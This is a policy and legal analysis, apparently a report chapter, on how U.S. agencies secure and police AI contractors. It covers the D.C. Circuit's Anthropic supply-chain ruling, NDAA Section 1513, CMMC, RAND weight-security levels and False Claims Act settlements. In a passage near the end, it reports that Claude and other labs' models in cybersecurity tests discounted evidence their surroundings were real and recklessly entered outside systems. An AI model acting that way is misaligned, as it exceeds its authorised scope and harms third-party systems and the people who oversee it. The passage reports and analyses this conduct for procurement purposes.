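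Under either statute, Northfield's best defense would be that the agency could take a milder measure. A supplier can fix poor security, but its refusal to accept a contract term may be final. The agency could require Northfield to rebuild its release system, have an outside firm inspect it, or pause deliveries until the system is rebuilt. Under Lin's approach, an agency that had not considered such measures would probably lose. Under the majority's, it might argue that checking each repair would take too long and that it preferred to stop using the supplier altogether. A careless supplier's risk of exclusion depends more on how courts treat these alternatives than on the meaning of "manipulate".

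### What the technology industry fears

CCIA objected to the ruling the day it was issued, in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), and at greater length a week later. CCIA is not neutral, because it had asked in March to file a brief supporting Anthropic. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a coalition of technology groups, filed another in April.

CCIA mainly objects that the court has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercion. Software companies routinely and openly limit how customers may use their products. If such a limit can be a supply chain risk, a company selling to the Pentagon cannot know which of its standard terms might later count against it. CCIA also thinks the ruling leaves suppliers exposed to unfair procedure.

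The first point is strong, though the ruling does not go quite as far as CCIA's account suggests. The Pentagon acted only after a dispute over a term it considered essential and after, according to the majority, Anthropic's restrictions had already blocked some government requests. A company whose license forbids reselling the software has no such history. Still, the majority did not make that history a legal requirement, so a supplier cannot rely on the difference.

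Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* also reports a concern that companies will be more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon. This could happen even though the court found that speech had not caused the exclusion, because keeping a dispute private is the safest way for a company to avoid an argument over whether its speech led to an exclusion.

In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors using Claude assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion does not require this, since it covers only work for the Pentagon. But a company that has to prove which of its programmers used Claude for which customer may decide that a complete ban is cheaper than keeping the records. The effect on Anthropic's private business could then be larger than the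 direct effect of what the court upheld.

The ruling surprised some experts too. On March 2, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) had called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not hold up in court. They wrote after Hegseth's post but before the formal letters, and Lin largely ruled as they had predicted on the measures announced in that post. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

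Congress could settle the disagreement with a short amendment. It could add the word "adversary" to FASCSA, as in Section 3252, or state that a restriction disclosed in a contract is not manipulation. It could also endorse the majority's view by expressly allowing agencies to exclude suppliers whose terms obstruct a mission, under separate standards and procedures. This last option would at least distinguish uncooperative suppliers from treacherous ones. The law is due to expire at the end of 2033, so Congress will have to revisit it eventually.

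### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objects that the Secretary skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

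Full-court rehearings are rare, and a majority of the court's active judges must vote for one. Anthropic must show that the panel's decision conflicts with other rulings or raises a question of exceptional importance, and it claims both. The conflict with the California ruling is the weaker ground, since the panel said the two cases concern different definitions. Exceptional importance is easier to show, because no other appeals court can hear a FASCSA case and correct the panel's reading.

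Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and judges may be more cautious about military technology. The court had not yet ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20.

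If the judges agree to rehear the case, they would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment while they consider it. That would not restore Anthropic's Pentagon business, because the exclusion took effect in March without a court order and would remain in force unless the judges suspended it. The panel refused to suspend it in April.

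## The Pentagon's security standards for AI contractors under the 2026 defense act

The exclusion laws are poorly suited to careless developers because Congress wrote them with saboteurs in mind. A purchasing standard addresses carelessness more directly because it specifies how well every bidder must protect its models. GSA's language model clause sets no such standard for model weights, and FedRAMP mostly covers only systems that handle government data. In December 2025, Congress used Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, to direct the Pentagon to write such a standard. A year later, the Pentagon had apparently published nothing under that section.

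### Who and what Section 1513 covers

The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The phrase "or other agreement" matters because the Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines the protected technology to include any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. Congress listed source code, model weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate the system. The section therefore covers the original weights on a developer's research cluster, which FedRAMP normally leaves out.

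The definition of a covered company is weaker because it leaves out developers that sell only through a cloud company and so have no agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov this way for several months in 2025. The cloud company would be covered as a host, but it cannot secure the developer's research cluster. The Pentagon could close this gap by making contractors pass the terms down to developers, as GSA does for some subcontractors, but the section does not require it to.

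The framework must address the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering by adversaries, counterfeit parts, and data poisoning, in which someone secretly adds examples to the training data to give the model a hidden fault. It must also cover continuous monitoring, incident reporting and staff training. The text is oddly narrow on insiders, listing risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" but not mentioning the developer's own engineers, who are best placed to copy the model's weights. The Pentagon can still cover them, because the list is not exhaustive and the requirement to address theft includes theft by employees.

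Congress wanted a stricter tier for the most capable AI systems, those of "highest interest to cyber threat actors". At the highest level, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the military and intelligence systems that Section 3252 also covers. This is a demanding standard for a commercial company. In the same passage, Congress directs the Pentagon to design the extra requirements for all its software where feasible, with AI-specific parts only where needed, which may make them less demanding.

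The framework does not bind contractors yet. The Pentagon must first amend its supplement to the FAR, "or take other similar action", to require companies to follow it. It must tailor the rules narrowly to what each company does, so that a firm that only stores a model does not have the same duties as the firm that trained it. It must also weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development.

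### A year without a published framework

The only deadline in Section 1513 is for a progress update, which the Pentagon owed the congressional defense committees within 180 days. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) puts that deadline at June 16, 2026. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself or for the contract rules. The framework must include an implementation timetable, so the Pentagon has no such timetable to follow until the framework exists.

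The update did not have to be public, and nothing public indicates whether the Pentagon delivered it. A companion provision, Section 1512, covers the Pentagon's own AI security policy and required a report on threats and defenses by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight when it balances costs and benefits. They cite Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum of June 5 also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Neither document forbids a strict standard, but officials who have just been told to buy faster have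 little reason to rush a rule that would slow them down, especially one with no deadline.

### How a standard becomes a condition of award

Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing rules as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), takes its title from the idea of extending CMMC to AI. CMMC checks how well contractors protect unclassified government information on their own networks. This information is either ordinary nonpublic information about a contract or "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which the government requires its holders to safeguard.

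| CMMC level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that state hackers are most likely to want | Level 2 plus 24 further requirements | A Pentagon team, every three years |

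A solicitation specifies the level a bidder needs. If the bidder has no current result at that level in the Pentagon's database, the contracting officer cannot award it the contract. The company can still compete for work that needs a lower level.

A company that falls short of full compliance at Level 2 or 3 can receive a conditional status if it scores at least 80% and meets the requirements that cannot be postponed. It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, or the status lapses. An existing contractor needs a current status before the Pentagon extends its contract, and it must require the appropriate level from subcontractors that handle the information. Each year a senior company official affirms that the company still complies, and a false affirmation can lead to fraud penalties.

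The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019, but contracts began to require it only on November 10, 2025. The Pentagon planned four yearly phases, starting with self-assessments. Outside assessments were to follow for Level 2 in November 2026 and for Level 3 in November 2027, and all applicable contracts were to include the requirements by November 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase before it began and opened a 60-day review, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 continue, and contractors must still protect controlled information, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*.

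Part of the problem was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100, when experts thought the program needed thousands, so companies faced long waits and high fees. The Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, since most respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* gives a less flattering explanation, that many businesses were struggling to meet standards that already applied to them. If so, the outside assessments would have exposed a problem that self-assessment had hidden.

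Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in August that it was the wrong time to loosen the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Because of the suspension, the program Congress chose as a foundation for the AI standards now relies mainly on companies assessing themselves. The shortage of assessors doesn't have to limit the AI standards, though. CMMC has to cover tens of thousands of companies, but only a handful train frontier models, and a Pentagon team could inspect those itself, as already planned for CMMC Level 3.

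CMMC protects the government's information, not the company's. A commercial model's weights are not normally controlled unclassified information, so a developer could pass Level 2 on the network where it keeps Pentagon documents while storing its weights on another network that no assessor examined. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, which might include an ordinary AI subscription. To carry out Section 1513, the Pentagon would have to keep CMMC's mechanism but change what it protects.

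### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is the usual starting point for such a standard. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. It then defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

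| RAND level | Should withstand | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

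RAND defines its levels by the attacks a developer could defeat, whereas CMMC's levels are lists of measures to take. A contracting officer cannot easily check that a developer would defeat a billion-dollar spying operation, so RAND also suggested measures for each level. At the middle of the scale, a developer would keep its weights on a few closely controlled systems, reduce the number of people with access to them, and hire outside experts to try to break in.

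Because a model's weights are large files, limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them is a useful way to slow theft. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them all would take more than eleven days, even for an intruder with full control of those servers, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk, so the same standard should also cover physical security and staff screening.

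*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft standard for the top level, level 5. It adds 43 controls to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind FedRAMP's older route, so it would fit Congress's instruction to use existing NIST documents. Its goal is protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce because companies have to plan these years ahead. The Pentagon therefore has to tell suppliers before they finish designing their data centers if it wants level 5 security from them by the end of the decade.

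Protecting the weights would satisfy only part of Section 1513, which also covers the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses these methods separately, listing 44 types of attack and using another five-level scale. A company can restrict access to a file of weights, but its methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

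Section 1513 does not use RAND's scale, but protection similar to that of national security systems suggests level 4 or higher, since foreign intelligence services are the main threat to those systems. National security systems vary a good deal, however, and the Pentagon would have to decide which ones to use for comparison.

Few developers say which level of RAND's security scale they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

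Some companies describe the attackers they expect to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic put into effect its ASL-3 security standard, designed to resist sophisticated criminal groups but not state programs that specifically target the company. In August 2025 xAI said its defenses were good enough to prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing. Both descriptions are close to RAND's level 3, though neither company offered an outside assessment to support its claim. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels, recommending between 2 and 4 depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but it does not claim that the company has reached them.

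If these statements are accurate, the leading developers' security in 2025 was at least one level below what Congress seems to want for the most capable models.

### Should the Pentagon demand a high level?

The best argument for a high security level is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It loses some of its commercial lead, but a foreign military that steals the weights gains a model that took years and billions of dollars to build, and can remove its safety restrictions. The developer will therefore tend to spend less on security than would be best for the country. ARI, an advocacy group, says Section 1513 "closes a dangerous gap". One of RAND's authors, writing for IFP, a think tank, wants a national sprint to level 5 and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. On that view, a criminal gang may soon be able to do what RAND expected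 of a state, and a developer that met level 3 in 2024 could fall below it without changing anything.

High security also reduces the risk of tampering, which is a more immediate danger for the Pentagon than theft. An intruder who can replace the weights can change how a military system behaves. A standard that required companies to record every change to the weights and have several people approve it would limit what an intruder or a disloyal employee could do. It would do much less to prevent sabotage by a company's own leaders, which was the Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic.

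The Pentagon may not have the buying power to make developers meet all these requirements. In 2025 it signed agreements with four frontier developers worth up to $200 million each (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A large AI data center costs billions, so no developer would rebuild its research facilities for one such agreement, and some would rather lose the business. Developers would more likely build a small, heavily protected system for the Pentagon's copy of the model and leave everything else unchanged. That would guard against tampering with the delivered copy, but a thief could still take the original. Because the law covers all the components used in development, the Pentagon would have grounds to refuse this arrangement, but it would have to be prepared to lose the supplier.

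Security at the level of military systems would also make staffing harder. It usually involves clearances, which are generally open only to US citizens, and American AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad. A company could restrict access to the weights and still keep these researchers on other work, but it would work more slowly.

A very high standard could also leave the Pentagon with nobody to buy from. In May 2026, according to Vincent, it reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. If it required level 5 now, probably none of the developers among them would qualify. It would then have to do without frontier models or give everyone a waiver, and people would soon stop taking the rule seriously. Competition law would probably not prevent such a requirement, since Section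 1513 authorizes it.

Nvidia openly publishes the weights of some of its models, so requiring it to protect those weights from theft would be pointless. The Pentagon still has reason to check whether anyone could have tampered with the training or with the copy it receives. A single requirement covering both theft and tampering would either exclude open models for no reason or exempt them from checks they need. The instruction to tailor the rules narrowly should let the Pentagon set separate requirements for each risk.

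These objections are strong against requiring level 5 at once, but much weaker against a requirement that rises over time. The Pentagon could require level 3 from developers of the most capable models now, send its own team to verify it, and set dates for reaching level 4. Some companies say they are already close to level 3, so most of the immediate cost would be in proving it. A developer that missed a later date could receive a conditional status, as under CMMC, with a fixed time to catch up. The Pentagon might keep postponing these dates, as it has for CMMC, so it would need enough alternative suppliers to enforce them.

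### Proposals to require disclosure

Several members of Congress have since proposed a more modest measure, requiring developers to tell the Pentagon how secure they are. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the fall of 2026, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions that nobody had asked for.

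Every 90 days the company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material weakness in a model. The incident reports would fill the gap that GSA's clause leaves on stolen weights. But the bill's security guidance is voluntary, so the company could truthfully report poor security every quarter and remain eligible. The reports would be most useful if contracting officers already had the power to act on them, which the rules under Section 1513 are supposed to provide.

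An earlier bill by Gillibrand, S. 4656 (2026), would require incident reports from AI contractors on new and existing contracts. Contractors would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights or data, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a weaker measure in June as an amendment to the 2027 defense act. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) expressly leaves contractors free to ignore the guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would instead have the security framework written by the National Security Agency, which knows far more about state hackers than a procurement office does.

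Banks has described the reporting duty as part of the defense act (Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*), but Congress had not passed the 2027 act by December 8. That day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, and the House released its own version. The two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), so the duties of AI contractors were not yet final. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot program for automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is stored and who can reach it. They would help the Pentagon do the continuous monitoring that Section 1513 calls for, but the pilot does not require any developer to protect its weights.

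## Enforcing security terms after a contract is signed

Until the Pentagon writes its standards for AI contractors, agencies have to rely on what each supplier has promised in its contract. Outsiders can rarely see a breach, so someone has to report it or inspect the supplier. Once the agency knows, it can choose from many penalties, up to a fraud case, but it may not want to use them if it cannot do without the supplier.

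### How an agency finds out

Agencies get most of their information about a supplier's security from the supplier. The company attests that it meets the terms, and under GSA's clause it must report a material violation within 72 hours. The agency may not learn of a violation if the company carelessly misses it or dishonestly decides that it was not material.

Resellers depend on the developer for information about the model. The June draft would have made contractors certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that developers typically do not share this information with their customers. It asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when the developer refuses to cooperate.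 That would be fair to a small reseller, but it would also give the reseller less reason to insist on an answer.

The government can also do its own inspections. The Pentagon has a center that assesses contractors' networks, and GSA may run automated tests on a model. GSA's tests examine the model's answers, so they would not reveal who can log in to the servers. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft also said that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. An auditor does not need to see the weights to check who can copy them, but a supplier might claim that its access records are a trade secret too.

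Sometimes the agency learns of a problem from a journalist or an outside security researcher. Employees are better placed to notice one, because they know both what the company has promised and what it does.

### From a warning letter to debarment

Suppose the benefits agency learns that Northfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, has been keeping prompts for a year, although its contract requires deletion after 30 days. The contracting officer would normally start with a cure notice, a letter that identifies the failure and gives the company a short time, often ten days, to correct it. The FAR's standard commercial terms also let the officer demand "adequate assurances" of future performance. This helps when the officer suspects a breach but cannot prove one, because a company can lose the contract solely for failing to give the assurances.

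The agency can also reject a service that does not meet the contract, demand that Northfield perform it again at no charge, or pay less for it. Paying less has little effect on a supplier when the price is already low. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer AI products to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, so withholding payment would have cost either company very little.

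A supplier that charges so little is hoping for later sales, so a poor performance rating may worry it more. Agencies record these ratings in a database, and other agencies generally consult them for three years when choosing suppliers. The supplier can contest a poor rating, which gives a busy official some reason to be lenient.

If Northfield still does not delete the prompts, the officer can terminate the contract for cause. The termination goes into the same federal records as a finding of nonresponsibility. But if a judge later finds that the agency did not have good cause, the termination legally counts as one for the government's convenience, and the agency has to pay Northfield's costs.

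The officer can also refer Northfield to the agency's suspension and debarment official. One missed deletion deadline would not justify debarment, but willfully missing the deadline or making a false statement about it might. On larger contracts, a company that finds credible evidence that it has defrauded the government must report this to the agency's inspector general. If its executives knowingly fail to do so, the agency has a separate ground for debarment.

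### When a broken promise becomes fraud

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. A company violates it by knowingly submitting a false claim for payment or using a false statement to get a claim paid. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of at least $14,308 at 2025 rates. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that a company can be liable for a false certification or an undisclosed vulnerability even if no attack happens.

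Breaking a contract is not in itself fraud. Suppose Northfield signed a statement that it deletes prompts after 30 days, then billed the agency every month. To win a fraud case, the government would have to prove that the statement was false, that Northfield knew it was false, and that it mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

Falsity is easy to prove here because the promise contains a number. It would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only "reasonable efforts", the standard in GSA's term on accuracy and objectivity. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that even without a signed statement, a bill can be misleading if it describes the service but omits that the company has violated an important requirement.

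Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company believed at the time, and that the company cannot rely on a harmless interpretation its lawyers thought of later. An email from an engineer warning Northfield's managers about the old prompts would be very damaging.

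*Escobar* set a demanding standard for the last element, materiality. A minor failing is not enough, and an agency's continued payment in full despite knowing about the violation is strong evidence that the promise did not matter to it.

The act also covers anyone who *causes* another company to submit a false claim. Under GSA's clause, a reseller can prove compliance partly with attestations from its subcontractors. If Northfield gave a reseller a false attestation and the reseller innocently billed the agency, the government could sue Northfield, even though the two have no contract and most contract remedies apply only to the reseller.

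If the agency had paid Northfield $10 million and could show that the service was worth $2 million less without the promised deletion, it could recover $6 million plus penalties. Under a $1 deal, it could recover little more than the penalties.

A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and usually much longer, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. An engineer who knows that a security attestation is false therefore has a strong financial reason to report it. SecurityInfoWatch says whistleblowers increasingly drive enforcement.

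### Five settlements

The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud by contractors in 2021. Five recent settlements give an idea of what it pursues.

| Announced | Who paid | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Raytheon did defense work on an internal network that lacked required safeguards |
| July 2025 | Illumina | $9.8 million | It sold gene-sequencing systems with vulnerable software and misrepresented how far the software met security standards |
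| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | A laboratory did not run antivirus tools, and the university reported a security score for a campus-wide network that did not exist |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | It did not meet the security terms of its Navy contracts |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | One of its business units did not meet the security terms of a Pentagon contract |

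Whistleblowers from inside the organizations brought the three 2025 cases. According to the Justice Department's announcements, they received between 18% and 23% of the money, including $1.9 million for a former Illumina manager.

Illumina's case is the closest to AI because it concerned the security of a product, while the other four concerned how an organization protected its own networks. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had exploited the product's security flaws, and Illumina settled without admitting the allegations. A developer that falsely told agencies its model had passed security tests would be in a similar position.

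Nightwing paid only because it had bought the Raytheon business involved. Mayer Brown (2026) concludes that a company planning an acquisition should check whether the target could face such claims. The same applies to anyone buying an AI start-up with federal customers.

LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, shows how unreliable self-assessment can be. The Pentagon's scoring system gives a contractor 110 points for meeting every requirement and deducts points for each one it misses, so the total can fall below zero. LOGZONE gave itself 110. Government assessors gave it a negative score in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the Justice Department promised to keep investigating such violations. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) links the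 case to a new anti-fraud task force and predicts closer scrutiny of self-assessments.

Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* concludes that security compliance is now a question of whether a company describes its contracts accurately. Lawyers who defend contractors have an interest in making the risk sound serious. The sums are small for large companies, and $9.8 million would hardly affect a frontier AI developer's budget. Such a developer would have more to fear from the investigation, which can take years and expose its internal emails, and from possible debarment over a false statement.

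None of the five cases involved an AI developer or stolen model weights. A developer can be punished under the act only for lying about a security measure that an agency asked for, or for hiding that it lacks one. Agencies have so far asked very little about how developers protect their weights, so a developer could protect them badly without ever making a false statement to the government.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

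In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. The agents entered through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for outside researchers, which Cathedral denied.

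If an agency was buying Claude directly from Anthropic at the time, under a contract that already included GSA's clause, Anthropic's duties would depend first on whether any of the exposed details were government data. Many contracts did not yet include the clause because it had taken effect only on October 19.

The June draft counted "Government email addresses" and "user account information" as government data if someone had submitted them to the model or to "related operational systems". The final text appears to keep this definition, since Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* does not list it among the revised definitions. An agency employee's Claude login details would probably qualify. A business card that a procurement officer gave to a salesperson probably would not, unless a sales database counts as a "related operational system", a term the Coalition had complained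 GSA left undefined.

Account records could also count as "government usage context", for instance if they showed an agency had bought hundreds of extra accounts for one investigative office.

If the intruders did see government data, Anthropic would have to decide whether this was a material violation of the clause. A break-in is not automatically a violation, because a company can take sensible precautions and still suffer one. Under the final text, an agency may learn of a minor intrusion from the news rather than from the company. The June draft's duty to report incidents would have been clearer. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), the draft would also have required the company to provide daily updates until it had resolved the incident and to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

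The clause's seven-day notice would not apply, because nobody had changed the model. FedRAMP's reporting rules would probably not apply either, since a sales system is normally outside the boundary its assessors examine. The reporting rules would apply if someone could use the stolen account details to get into the government service.

On the known facts, the agency would have a weak case for using the intrusion to exclude Anthropic. The intrusion is not a listed cause for debarment, and a supply chain exclusion would require some path from a sales database to the model that the agency uses. Stolen contact details help criminals write convincing fake emails to federal employees, but the agency can deal with that by warning those employees.

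A sensible contracting officer would ask Anthropic for a written account of which federal users' details the intruders saw and what the company had done about the software. If Anthropic refused, the officer could demand assurances and eventually terminate the contract, and the refusal would be a better ground for termination than the intrusion. A false answer would be more serious, because it could support a fraud case and a referral for debarment.

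The officer should also be careful about whose account to believe, since neither side's statement can replace an independent report. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) points to Cathedral's links to Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with other developers to sell AI to the Pentagon. Those links do not make Cathedral's findings wrong, and Anthropic confirmed part of them, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the incident down.

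### A hidden recorder and some runaway tests

On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

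The allegation concerns the supplier's own security, which GSA's clause barely covers. A recorder in a meeting room would pick up business plans and perhaps research methods, but probably no government data, so OpenAI would have had little or nothing to report under the clause. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act does cover the methods behind an AI system, so the Pentagon could require protection against this kind of spying once it writes the rules.

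Debarring OpenAI over an employee who spied on its executives would make little sense. Under the FAR, an agency can hold a company responsible for an employee's misconduct if the employee was doing the company's work or the company knew and approved. An employee who spies on executives is acting against the company. An agency could still reasonably ask how OpenAI checks its staff, because the next such employee might try to steal the model weights.

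Incidents during safety testing in the summer of 2026 raise the question of whether a model does what its developer expects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents. The Hugging Face break-in involved OpenAI's models.

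GSA's clause would not have required any of these developers to tell an agency about the incidents, because the tests involved no government data and the developers had not changed a product that an agency was already using. Yet the incidents are better evidence of the risk of buying an AI agent than the theft of a contact list is, because an agent that misjudges whether a target is real could make the same mistake on a government network. An agency planning to let a model run programs on its network would want to see the developer's investigation and test the model under similar conditions, and it could require both in the contract.

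The incidents would be a poor reason to exclude only one company, because at least four leading American developers had them. An agency that excluded all four would have few of the most capable models to choose from.

### When the buyer cannot easily leave

A threat to end a contract works only if the supplier believes it. The clearest evidence comes from an older technology, cloud computing. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The government kept buying from Microsoft, and FedRAMP approved another of the company's cloud products despite its reviewers' doubts. A major reason for the approval, according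 to ProPublica's investigation, was that agencies were already using the product.

Agencies depend less on any one AI developer than they do on Microsoft. Several civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of the president's order, though the Pentagon gave itself six months. Staff who use a chatbot to summarize documents can switch to a rival the same afternoon, but an agency that has built an AI agent around one model has to rewrite the agent's instructions, repeat its tests and check how the new model handles unusual cases.

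A replacement model needs security approval, which took ChatGPT Enterprise four months even in FedRAMP's priority lane. An agency that looks for another supplier only after its current one fails could be without a suitable model for months. OMB's April 2025 procurement guidance tells agencies to guard against this kind of dependence, for example by ensuring they can take their data with them. Keeping a second model approved and tested costs money, but it makes the agency's threat to switch suppliers credible.

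Waivers weaken even bans that Congress has enacted. Under the Department of Defense's rules, when a contractor reports finding banned telecommunications equipment, the report goes to the contracting officer, who consults the office that needs the work on how to proceed. That office usually has the most to lose if the contractor stops. A waiver is reasonable when removing a component immediately would halt an important operation, but a supplier that expects one has less reason to remove the component quickly.

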